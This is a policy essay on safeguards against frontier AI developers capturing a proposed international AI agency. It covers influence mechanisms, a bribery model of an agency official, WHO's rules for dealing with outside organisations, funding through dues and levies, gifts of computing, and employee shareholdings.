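# Safeguards against capture of an international AI agency by frontier developers

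## What an international AI agency would do and how firms could capture it

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would oversee the most capable AI systems on behalf of its member states. No such body exists, but heads of government, UN officials and researchers have proposed versions that differ in name, legal form and powers. "The agency" here means any of them. It would oversee frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

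These same firms hold most of the expertise, data and computing power that the agency would need. An inspector who wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid has to get the model from the firm, will probably need the firm's engineers to explain how it behaves, and may hope to work for the firm one day. So the agency could drift into serving the industry that governments created it to oversee, a problem that economists and political scientists call regulatory capture.

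### The proposed functions

The least intrusive job that governments might give the agency is assessing evidence, in which experts collect what researchers know about the abilities and dangers of current models and report it to governments. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already does some of this, without power over any firm. The agency could go further by setting standards for which tests a developer must run and what safeguards a given result calls for. It could also inspect firms against those standards, using staff or hired testers to examine models, records and perhaps data centres. The most intrusive job is licensing, which requires a firm to get the agency's permission before it trains or releases certain models.

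A firm gains more by influencing the agency's heavier functions, such as licensing, than its lighter ones, such as scientific reporting. An unfavourable paragraph in a scientific report slightly damages a developer's reputation, while a refused licence could keep a finished model off the market for months. The lighter functions still need protection, because standards rest on evidence, inspectors test against standards, and licensing officers rely on inspectors' findings. A developer that shapes the evidence may therefore not need to pressure the licensing officer.

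### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

The most specific call from governments came in September 2026. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They also asked UN member states to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. This role covers standard-setting and inspection but not licensing. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore were among the signatories, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India did not sign. Three weeks later, scientists made a similar appeal, which Reuters covered in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

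On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent oversight, "within the next year" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The elements he listed include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). A day later he told the Security Council that companies must be held accountable too. He argued that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

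The framework could end as a list of principles with a small secretariat, or its oversight clause could grow into an agency with inspectors. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline falls to a successor whom the UN had yet to select when he spoke. The AFP report in The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. The absence of both countries from the September statement also suggests that such regulation is unlikely. However, the two governments agreed in September to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). And 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown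 AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The design of the agency is therefore still open, and firms can influence it before the agency hires its first inspector.

### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms. People use the term more loosely, often for any rule that a large company likes.

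Both conditions have to hold for an outcome to count as capture. If the agency misses a dangerous model because its member states underfunded it and its testers were careless, and no firm contributed to either problem, that is an ordinary failure. If a developer's engineers persuade the agency to replace a test that gives false alarms with one that works better, industry has influenced the outcome, but it isn't capture because the public benefits.

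Participation by itself therefore does not prove capture. Regulators need access to the firms and to their technical knowledge, and Wei and colleagues consider some industry involvement inevitable and desirable. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, addressed the Bridgetown summit by video. French President Emmanuel Macron told the same summit that 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security alongside 18 heads of state and government. Neither fact is evidence of capture, and an agency that refused to hear from developers would probably test their models badly.

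This definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what goals AI regulation should serve and collected 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but beyond that the experts diverged, naming innovation, competitiveness, community empowerment and legal certainty, among others. A critic who ranks these goals differently can call almost any decision captured, and companies have made this accusation themselves when it suited them. This is a reason to write the agency's goals, and their order of priority, into its founding text, so that critics and defenders of a later decision would at least judge it by the same standard.

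Capture can also have more kinds of outcome than public debate usually considers. Much of that debate follows the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory, in which established firms welcome strict rules that keep newcomers out. Later research also describes rules that are too weak, rules that regulators enforce against only some firms, and damage to the regulator itself. A regulator can lack the money to enforce anything, or it can have two mandates, such as safety and industry promotion, and pursue only one.

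### The mechanisms of influence

Wei and colleagues sort the ways firms influence policy into 15 mechanisms, in five families. They held 17 online interviews with experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They showed the experts an early version of the list and asked which mechanisms mattered most in AI policy at the time. Two interviews were with current or former US congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

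| Family | Mechanisms (number of interviews out of 17, where Wei and colleagues give one) |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy (13); procedural obstruction (1) |
| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes (4); private threats (0); revolving door |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting (15); information management (9); information overload (1) |
| Cultural capture | Status (7); relationship networks; group identity |
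| Indirect capture | Academic capture (10); private regulator capture; public relations; media capture |

Agenda-setting, which ranked first with 15, means steering which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms. The experts described companies telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, or that safety and innovation conflict. A subtler form is for a company to publish its own safety policy before any regulator has written one. Interviewees gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House's voluntary commitments, both from 2023, as examples of announcements that set the terms for later regulation. An agency that had to write standards from scratch on a short deadline would be an easy target for this, because a developer that brought a finished test would be supplying the standards committee's first draft.

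Advocacy (13) is lobbying through private meetings, dinners and hearings. Industry organisations employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year were with industry. Information management (9) means choosing what regulators get to know. One example from the interviews was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models.

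Academic capture (10) is indirect. Researchers who study large models often depend on companies for computing power and funding, and policymakers then turn to those researchers for neutral advice. One interviewee recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and finding that a large share had. An agency that recruited its experts only from outside industry would still have to ask about their ties to AI companies.

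Status (7) is a form of cultural capture. Officials defer to people they see as technically or socially above them, and the chief executive of a famous AI company is often both. Firms can gain influence this way without paying anyone, and many of the experts doubted that targeted measures could do much about cultural capture.

The counts show what a small, non-random group of experts considered important, not how often each mechanism is used or succeeds. Most interviewees did not believe that firms had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three talked about firms using regulation against competitors. Wei and colleagues warn that their results, which concern US policy, may not apply to international institutions.

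If the AI industry was united against restraint in early 2024, it no longer is. The Express Tribune reported that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower AI development, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Guterres himself has cited warnings from people building the technology as a reason to act, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Developers who give such warnings are also setting the agenda, though they are pushing towards regulation and may well be serving the public. Even so, a handful of developers have a large say in which dangers an agency would look for first.

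One of the 2024 experts thought that developers were not yet trying to build competitive barriers through regulation because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason is much weaker now that the companies whose leaders met at the White House in September 2026 are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure.

The larger change concerns the regulator's structure. In 2024, no expert thought that firms were seeking capture through the design of governing institutions. By July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expected that the industry and the US administration could soon converge on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could work well or badly, but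 the firms it would regulate would be helping to design it.

### A model of the official who stays silent

The 1991 paper *The Politics of Government Decision-Making: A Theory of Regulatory Capture*, by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, presents a model that shows roughly how strong a safeguard against one kind of capture has to be.

The model has three parties: a legislature, a supervisor who works for it, and a regulated firm. The firm knows something about itself that the legislature does not (in the original model, its production costs). The supervisor sometimes finds proof of this information, which it can hide but not forge. The firm profits if the legislature stays ignorant, so it has a reason to share some of that profit with the supervisor in return for silence.

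Much of the value is lost when a firm shares its gains, however, because outright bribes are illegal and the firm has to use clumsier rewards, such as a consultancy, a favour or the prospect of a good job.

Applied to the agency, the legislature becomes the member states and the supervisor becomes an official who has just found that a new model fails a safety test. Let S be the firm's stake in concealment, the money it gains if the result stays hidden. Let k be the share of that value that the firm can pass to the official. The firm will spend at most S on silence, so the official can receive at most k × S. Let r be the official's reward for reporting honestly, counting pay, promotion and reputation as well as any punishment that honesty avoids. The official reports honestly if

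r ≥ k × S.

If S = $100 million and k = 0.05, the reward for honesty must be at least $5 million. That is 25 years of salary at $200,000 a year, far more than an agency could offer for a single honest report. These figures and all those in the table below are illustrative, since nobody has measured S or k for a frontier developer.

Pay alone is not enough, so the designer also has to reduce the other side of the inequality. A cooling-off period, a fixed time that must pass before an official may take work with the industry, lowers k because a job that starts in two years is worth less to the official than one that starts next month, and the firm may not keep its promise. Suppose k falls to 0.02. An independent laboratory lowers S, because one official's silence is worth little to the firm if someone else is likely to find the same fault. If the laboratory has an 80% chance of finding it anyway,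 concealment preserves the firm's gain only one time in five, and S falls to an expected $20 million.

| Safeguards in place | S | k | Smallest reward that keeps the official honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 0.05 | $5 million |
| Cooling-off period | $100 million | 0.02 | $2 million |
| Independent laboratory | $20 million | 0.05 | $1 million |
| Both | $20 million | 0.02 | $400,000 |

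The two safeguards strengthen each other because k and S are multiplied together. The last figure is still a lot of money, but a career, a pension and the threat of dismissal could plausibly add up to it.

Laffont and Tirole also found that a legislature worried about collusion does better to reduce what the firm has at stake, even at some loss of efficiency. The agency could do this by making a failed test less damaging to the firm. If failure leads to a required repair and a second test rather than a ban, the firm has less reason to hide problems. This would also weaken deterrence, perhaps too much for the most dangerous models.

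The inequality is sensitive to S, and $100 million could easily be too low for a leading model. If S is $10 billion and both safeguards work as in the table, the required reward is $40 million. With that much at stake, the agency cannot let any important finding depend on one person's honesty.

The model also covers only officials who know the truth and hide it. An official who has absorbed a developer's view of which risks matter will report honestly and still reach the developer's conclusion. The formula therefore leaves out agenda-setting, the mechanism that the 2024 experts named most often. Cooling-off periods do little against this, but an independent laboratory does more because it gives officials facts that did not come from the firm.

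### Capture through member states

A firm could gain influence over the agency through its member states, without approaching the agency's staff. Member states would write the agency's mandate, fund it and vote on its governing board. If a developer wins over its home government, it gains that government's vote, and the delegate who casts it breaks no rule, because delegates are supposed to follow instructions from their capitals.

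How much a single captured government can do depends on the voting rule. On a hypothetical board of 30 states, one government could block a standard if decisions required consensus. If they required a two-thirds majority, blocking would take 11 votes and passing would take 20. Under either rule, it is easier to block a measure than to pass one, which fits the experts' fear of weak rules better than Stigler's picture of strict ones. The home states of frontier developers would also have leverage beyond their votes, because much of what the agency would want to inspect is on their territory, and they could withhold funding or refuse to join.

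The European Union, where national governments share power over common rules, offers a small precedent. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Wei and colleagues report that lobbyists in Europe also appealed to national interests to win more lenient rules for local AI companies. Such appeals may lead a government to treat a firm's interest as its own.

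The US government and the leading AI developers have already set out a common position. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its official name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had previously promised it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it after consulting with industry.

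It is unclear whether this is capture. The companies clearly have influence, since they are parties to the accord and will have a say in who oversees it, but harm to the public has not been established. Experts disagree about the accord, and two months is too short a time to tell who is right. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as balancing regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

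The influence condition is also hard to apply. Trump has his own reason for refusing limits, since he describes AI as a race with China that has no second place. A government that votes against strong inspections for that reason is not captured if it would have done so without the companies' influence. But the experts reported in 2024 that companies had been pressing the same arms-race argument on US policymakers, so an outsider has little hope of telling whether such a vote reflects the government's own view or the companies' influence.

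The accord allows governments to turn its steps into law over time. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this, because a rule that codifies what they already do requires nothing new of them and forces competitors to do the same. If the United States joined the agency, its delegates could propose that the international standard be the same audits, done by auditors who work in partnership with the companies. Cooling-off periods and limits on shareholdings for the agency's staff would not prevent that proposal. Member states could agree to disclose their own meetings with developers, but a European interviewee who had considered disclosure of lobbyists' meetings expected it to help only slightly.

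## Deciding which firms and donors the agency may deal with

The agency's staff will have to decide which outsiders to work with and on what terms. A developer may offer to lend an engineer, or a foundation whose wealth comes from AI shares may offer to pay for a conference. Either offer might help the agency, but it could also make the agency dependent on the donor.

The World Health Organization (WHO) still decides which companies, campaign groups, foundations and universities it may deal with under detailed rules in the World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016). Much of the framework's procedure would suit an AI agency, but its best-known rule, a complete ban on dealing with certain industries, would not.

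### How WHO vets an outsider

WHO's staff first classify an outside organisation as a nongovernmental organisation, a private sector entity, a philanthropic foundation or an academic institution. Control matters more than legal form, so a charity that a company governs counts as a private sector entity, as does a trade association. If company money influences a charity without controlling its decisions, WHO can still classify it as a charity but apply some of the stricter rules for companies. An AI agency would often need this middle option, because many research groups depend on developers for grants or computing power.

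Staff then classify the engagement, meaning what the organisation and WHO would do together. There are five types:

- participation, which means attending meetings, consultations or hearings;
- resources, which are money or gifts in kind;
- evidence, which is information and technical knowledge;
- advocacy, which is joint work to raise awareness of an issue;
- technical collaboration, such as developing products or training people.

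The next step is due diligence, which means checking an organisation's ownership, funding and conduct before dealing with it. According to WHO's manual for staff, the organisation must supply its founding document, the names of its board members, donors, parent company and subsidiaries, and a signed statement about ties to the tobacco and arms industries. Staff compare this with press reports, company profiles and legal records.

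After due diligence on the organisation, staff assess the risks of the particular proposal. They look for conflicts of interest, meaning interests that compromise someone's independence in a task or could reasonably be seen to. They also ask whether the engagement would launder the organisation's reputation or give it an advantage over competitors. Routine proposals get a simplified check. A proposal that raises a conflict of interest or touches on standard-setting can go to a central unit of specialists.

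WHO should go ahead with an engagement only if the benefits to public health outweigh the remaining risks and the cost of managing them. But the central unit only makes a recommendation, and the manager who proposed the engagement makes the final decision. This is a weakness, because a manager whose programme is short of money has a reason to find the risks acceptable. An AI agency would do better to give its central unit a veto and let managers appeal to the governing board.

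Finally, WHO publishes a summary of the organisation's information in an online register and reports to its member states every year. Governments can also read the due diligence and risk assessments. If WHO later discovers that a donation broke the rules, it has to return the money.

Some of WHO's limits apply regardless of a proposal's merits. Companies take no part in its decisions, which belong to the member states. WHO must also protect its standards from undue influence, starting when staff begin gathering information. It does not engage with the tobacco industry, with organisations that further that industry's interests, or with the arms industry.

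### How the procedure has worked

In 2019, WHO commissioned an evaluation of the framework's first three years. According to the invitation to participants, which the International Baby Food Action Network reproduced in *Evaluation of WHO's Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors (FENSA)* (2019), the evaluation covered how staff had carried out the rules but not whether the rules were right.

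Even so, the results were poor. *19.5 Engagement with NSAs*, by the People's Health Movement (PHM), a network of health activists, quotes the evaluators, who praised the framework as a precedent for the UN system but found that staff had applied it in an "ad hoc, fragmented and unsystematic manner". They pointed to too little money, no organisation-wide plan, a perception that senior managers had been slow to back the framework, and staff who were tired of reforms. Their recommendations included a system for tracking engagements and easier access to expert advice.

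Two online consultations that WHO held while preparing an action plan on alcohol show these failures in practice. Leung and Casswell (2021), in *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes*, found that organisations with known links to the alcohol industry sent 43 of the 189 submissions in 2019 and 63 of the 251 in 2020. WHO asked participants about their financial ties to alcohol but not to tobacco, although it had promised to have no dealings with the tobacco industry. Participants included groups representing the brewer AB InBev, in which the tobacco company Altria held a 10% stake, and 21 think tanks from the Atlas Network, which had recently received money from British American Tobacco.

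The public register did not show these links. Leung and Casswell found 218 organisations in it but could not identify any from the alcohol industry, because WHO had listed only organisations with which it had a formal long-term relationship. When WHO met alcohol companies online in 2021, it published the agenda but no minutes or list of participants.

Leung and Casswell used only public documents, so they could not tell whether staff had skipped the checks or had done them without publishing anything. They also did not show that the industry's submissions changed the plan. But the tobacco links were easy enough for two outside researchers to find, and WHO added a question about tobacco and arms to its next consultation.

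The same gap could easily open in AI, where the largest companies own stakes in one another. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. If the agency's staff checked only the organisation named on a form, they could accept help from a cloud provider without noticing that it part-owned a developer whose model they were about to test.

Before the evaluation began, WHO (2019) had told its governing board about two more problems. It was struggling to define how far outsiders could contribute to its standards, because it needed some of their data but feared their influence, and it had not settled how to pay for due diligence across the whole organisation. NCD Alliance (2026), a campaign network on noncommunicable diseases, said that by the board's February 2026 session the number of proposals involving companies was growing. The network asked WHO to name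 the companies in its reports, which suggests that governments and the public still cannot easily see which firms WHO works with.

### The dispute over the framework

Some health groups opposed the framework while it was still a draft. Medicus Mundi International, speaking also for PHM, called it a "Trojan horse" that would legitimise private influence over WHO's decisions. Marc Rodwin, a law professor whom PHM quotes, objected that the term "non-state actor" puts businesses and public-interest groups on an equal footing. Business associations, like campaign groups, can gain "official relations" with WHO, which lets them attend meetings of its governing bodies and ask to speak, but not vote. IBFAN complained that they all wear badges of the same colour.

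This objection is fair about access but less so about the rules as a whole. WHO cannot accept company money for standard-setting, borrow staff from companies or cosponsor their meetings, but it does not apply the same blanket bans to campaign groups. An AI agency could keep these stricter rules for companies and also deny trade associations a standing invitation to its board.

A second complaint is that the framework leaves too much to staff judgement. Bill Jeffery, a food lawyer, argued in *WHO Framework of engagement with non-State actors (FENSA)* that the framework draws clear lines only for tobacco and arms and sets no limit on a company's financial influence. For other industries that harm health, staff need only exercise "particular caution". NCD Alliance wants WHO to also stop engaging in policymaking with producers of alcohol, unhealthy food, sugary drinks, breast-milk substitutes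 and fossil fuels.

Critics also dispute what a conflict of interest is. Rodwin (2020), in *WHO's Attempt to Navigate Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest*, argued that WHO's guidance to governments on nutrition departs from the usual legal meaning. In law, only a person or institution that owes a duty can have a conflict of interest. An official who takes a brewer's money while drafting alcohol taxes has one, but a brewer that lobbies against those taxes is pursuing its own interest. Rodwin objected that the guidance lets governments work with companies whenever benefits exceed risks, without a separate check for conflicts.

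WHO's framework similarly weighs benefits against risks, and an AI agency should be wary of this approach. The benefit of free computing is easy to count in dollars, but nobody can put a dollar value on the chance that a grateful official writes a slightly softer test. A larger gift therefore looks better under this approach, even though it also brings more danger. The agency should first ask whether accepting an offer would create a conflict of interest in its regulatory work, and refuse if so. It should weigh benefits against risks only for offers that pass this test.

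The framework's defenders stress that it improved on WHO's earlier policies. The evaluators noted that WHO had previously kept separate policies for different kinds of organisation, and even Leung and Casswell describe the framework as the first comprehensive one of its kind from a UN agency. According to WHO's record of a board meeting in January 2024, Canada said the framework had brought consistency, transparency and rigour to decisions on official relations. In *Report on the implementation of the framework of engagement with non-state actors*, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said that it had supplied the same information as everyone else and that it supported working with a broad range of organisations.

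Both sides have a point. A common procedure gives critics a standard for judging WHO, and Leung and Casswell used it to show that WHO had broken its own rules. But a procedure with few fixed limits depends on well-funded staff who are willing to refuse money, and the evaluation suggests that WHO had too few such staff.

### Why the agency cannot exclude AI firms

The obvious way to remove discretion is to treat frontier developers as WHO treats tobacco companies. This works for tobacco because WHO needs very little from the industry. Researchers can buy cigarettes in a shop and count deaths in hospital records. The separate treaty on tobacco control also requires governments to protect their policies from the industry.

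An AI agency has no such alternative. It cannot buy an unreleased model, and developers usually offer released models through an online service that hides the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Inspectors would need those weights, or at least deep access to the model, along with training records and internal safety test results. If the agency refused all contact with a developer, it would be exempting that developer from inspection.

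WHO's framework also assumes that most contact is voluntary. A drug company that dislikes the terms of a partnership can refuse it, and so can WHO. An agency with inspection powers would have a second kind of contact with firms, which neither side could refuse.

The agency can draw its line between these two kinds of contact. Developers would be legally required to give inspectors access to models, hand over records and answer questions, and the agency would owe them nothing in return. Gifts, loans of staff, joint conferences and joint publicity are voluntary, so the agency could be as strict about them with AI firms as WHO is with tobacco firms. The hard cases are in between, as when a developer volunteers data that would help the agency write a standard. The agency may need the data and so cannot always refuse it, but it can accept it in writing, publish as much as security allows and have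 its own staff repeat the analysis.

### Who should pay for the agency

An agency that is short of money will find it hard to keep strict rules on gifts. IBFAN linked WHO's adoption of the framework to member states' failure to fund WHO properly, and Rodwin also discussed the dispute in the context of cuts in their contributions.

States can fund an agency through assessed contributions, the membership dues each country owes under an agreed scale. These dues covered only about a sixth of WHO's approved budget for 2024–25. Voluntary donations from governments, foundations and others had to cover most of the rest, and donors often tie them to particular projects. In 2022, member states agreed to raise their dues in steps towards half of the core budget by 2030–31.

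Dues protect the agency from companies but not from large states. The United States owed 22% of WHO's dues when it gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave. If an AI agency raised $200 million a year in dues divided in the same proportions, a US withdrawal would cost it $44 million a year. A reserve fund could cover the loss for a while, but the threat of withdrawal would add to the leverage the United States already has as home to several frontier developers.

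Fees are the main alternative. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, gets roughly nine-tenths of its income from drug companies. It can spread these fees over a large industry, whereas an AI agency might have six companies to charge. Suppose it tested 20 models a year at $10 million each. If developers thought the tests too strict and held back two models, the agency would lose a tenth of its $200 million budget. WHO also charges companies to evaluate certain products, but only to recover its costs, which is a sensible limit for an AI agency.

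A levy would require every developer above a certain size to pay, whether or not it had a model under review. Companies that use WHO's influenza surveillance network pay towards its pandemic preparedness work, which is a partial precedent. But if the agency received a fixed percentage of developers' revenue, its budget would grow with the industry, and it would lose money whenever it kept a product off the market. Member states can avoid this by setting the total levy first and using revenue only to decide each developer's share. If one developer's sales fell because it had failed a test, the others would pay more and the agency's income would stay the same.

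| Source of money | Present use | Who could put pressure on the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | About a sixth of WHO's 2024–25 budget | Large member states, by withholding dues or leaving |
| Voluntary donations | Most of the rest of WHO's budget | Any large donor, by choosing projects or stopping payment |
| Fees | Roughly nine-tenths of the European Medicines Agency's income | Firms that delay or withdraw applications |
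| Levy with a fixed total | None for frontier AI; influenza is a partial precedent | States that fail to collect it, and firms that lobby them |

A $200 million budget could reasonably combine $120 million in dues with $80 million from a levy. A developer with 40% of the industry's revenue would pay $32 million, or 16% of the budget, and could not lawfully withhold it. National governments should collect the levy and pass it on, so the agency never has to ask a developer for payment. The plan's weakness is political, because each government would have to pass a law, and the home states of the largest developers would matter most. If those states refused, higher dues from the other members would be safer than donations from the firms.

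### Gifts in kind

Developers can offer things that the agency may find harder to refuse than cash. WHO's framework treats free goods and services as contributions, so the rules on money apply to them too. A company's gift must not support standard-setting, make a programme dependent on the company or give the company any privilege, and the company may not use the gift in advertising.

Computing credits, which are prepaid time in a data centre, could make the agency dependent on the donor even though the agency would spend them on its own work. Staff would write their software for the donor's chips and tools, and moving elsewhere when the credits ran out could be slow and expensive. The donor might also learn which tests the agency was running.

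Free use of a developer's AI models needs two rules. When inspectors need a model to test it, access is part of the firm's legal duty, and the agency should not record it as a gift. When staff want the same model to write code or summarise documents, the agency should pay the normal price. Otherwise its daily work would come to depend on a product it may one day have to restrict.

WHO is strictest about secondments, or loans of staff, and accepts none from companies. It can borrow people from universities, foundations and campaign groups, but when member states adopted the framework, they asked for criteria that would take into account a two-year limit and the exclusion of managerial and sensitive posts. WHO also sends proposals for unpaid consultants who stay on an outside organisation's payroll to its central unit, which makes it harder to bring in a company's employee as a consultant instead.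 An AI agency should adopt all of these rules. It could not borrow some of the best engineers, but it could still hire them or question them during an inspection.

WHO's framework does not cover purchases, which come under separate financial rules, and this gap would matter more in AI. If a cloud company sold the agency $10 million of computing for $1 million, it would in effect be giving the agency $9 million. If other public customers cannot get a discount, the agency should count it as a gift.

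### An offer of $20 million of computing

Suppose a frontier developer offers the agency $20 million worth of free computing, to use within a year. The figures in this example are invented.

The offer is easy to classify because a company is offering a resource in kind. Nothing would change if the offer came from a foundation that the company controlled. In due diligence, staff would check who owns the data centre, which other developers that owner has invested in, whether the donor has broken the agency's rules before, and whether any of the donor's models are awaiting a decision. If any are, the agency should refuse the whole offer. In this example, none are, and the donor's record is clean.

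The risk then depends on how the agency would use the computing. Its staff want to spend $12 million on testing new models from every developer, $5 million on working out the pass mark for a new safety standard, and $3 million on courses for inspectors from poorer member states.

The $5 million is for standard-setting, and WHO's rules forbid companies from contributing to that. The $12 million is unacceptable because the donor has a direct commercial interest in its own test results and its rivals'. Running the tests on the donor's machines might also expose the questions before its next model is tested on them. The agency still needs this computing power, and should pay for it from dues and the levy.

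The courses are different, because the donor has at most an indirect interest in them. WHO's rules call for caution in such cases and for inviting other companies with a similar interest to contribute. The rules require more care as one donor's share grows but give no figure, which Jeffery criticised. The agency could set its own limits, say 10% of a programme's cost from any one firm and 20% from the whole industry. If the courses cost $10 million, the agency could accept $1 million from the donor and another $1 million from competitors.

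| Proposed use | Amount offered | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new models | $12 million | Refuse |
| Setting a pass mark | $5 million | Refuse |
| Courses for inspectors | $3 million | Accept $1 million, and pool it with up to $1 million from other firms |

Pooling gifts from several developers makes an acceptable gift safer, but it does not justify taking money the agency should otherwise refuse, such as the $12 million for testing. Suppose the agency already pays for $48 million of computing for its tests. A gift of $12 million from one developer would make up 20% of the new total, while gifts of $3 million from each of four developers would make up 5% apiece. With four donors, no single firm could expect much favour, but the industry would still supply 20%, and all four firms would prefer lenient tests. Jeffery quotes a report from WHO's technical consultation on nutrition, in which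 legal experts concluded that one actor's conflict of interest does not balance out another's.

Before taking the $1 million, the agency should publish the agreement and record the gift at the price it would otherwise have paid. The donor should get no publicity rights and should not be able to see how staff use the machines, and the courses should not train inspectors only on the donor's tools. The agency must also be able to run the courses without the gift next year. If the developer insists on giving the full $20 million or nothing, the agency should decline the whole offer.

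## Disclosure and sale of shares in AI companies

Rules on gifts keep developers' money out of the agency's budget, but a new inspector could still own shares in a developer. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm has to find a way to pay an official for silence. It doesn't need to pay an official who already profits when its AI system passes a test. If a failed test would lower the share price by 10%, an official with $4 million of shares stands to lose $400,000, or two years of salary at $200,000. The firm has done nothing illegal and may not know that the official owns the shares.

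### Why AI experts are a hard case

AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to receive them. A stock option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share later. Equity usually vests over several years, meaning that employees earn it by staying and lose any unvested part when they leave.

Employees of AI companies can hold very large amounts of equity. Just before Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, about 1.77 billion of its shares were tied to options and 1.03 billion to restricted stock units. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) put the average at $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. The typical employee has less, because early staff hold far more than recent recruits and some of the equity probably belongs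 to people who have left. But Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had holdings worth over $10 million, which is 50 years' pay for an official earning $200,000 a year.

The agency could avoid the problem by hiring only people who have never owned such shares, but this would exclude most people who have trained a frontier model. Other regulators have an easier task, since a food scientist with shares in a listed food company can usually sell them within a day, whereas an AI engineer may have no legal way to sell for months.

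### How staff can sell in late 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Most staff shares are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that employees, former employees, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to 10% of their locked-up holdings from the first day. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the lock-up ends for 303 to 353 million restricted shares on each of 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and for another 1.7 billion after the company's annual results. More shares are released over the following year, so an engineer who left for the agency today might not be able to sell everything until late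 2027.

OpenAI is still private and expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until then, its staff can sell their shares mainly through sales that the company organises, and the company decides when and how much they can sell. In one such sale in October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that sellers needed to have held their shares for at least two years and could each sell up to $30 million. In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

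Employees who leave an AI company can lose priority when they sell their shares. Fortune (2024) reported that in OpenAI's December 2024 sale, current employees had priority over former ones if people offered more shares than the buyer wanted. An engineer who resigns to join the agency and plans to sell her shares afterwards could be unable to sell them in a similar sale.

Staff at Google and Meta have fewer difficulties, because both companies have been listed for years and employees can usually sell whatever has vested.

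### The choices, from disclosure to a ban

The mildest rule is confidential disclosure, in which staff give the agency's ethics office a signed declaration of interests listing their jobs, investments, funding and other ties. This is easy to run, and people may be franker when the form isn't public. However, outsiders cannot check it, and an ethics office under pressure to fill a post may decide that a large holding is harmless. Public disclosure lets journalists and rival firms look for mistakes but gives staff less privacy, and officials can keep their shares under either rule.

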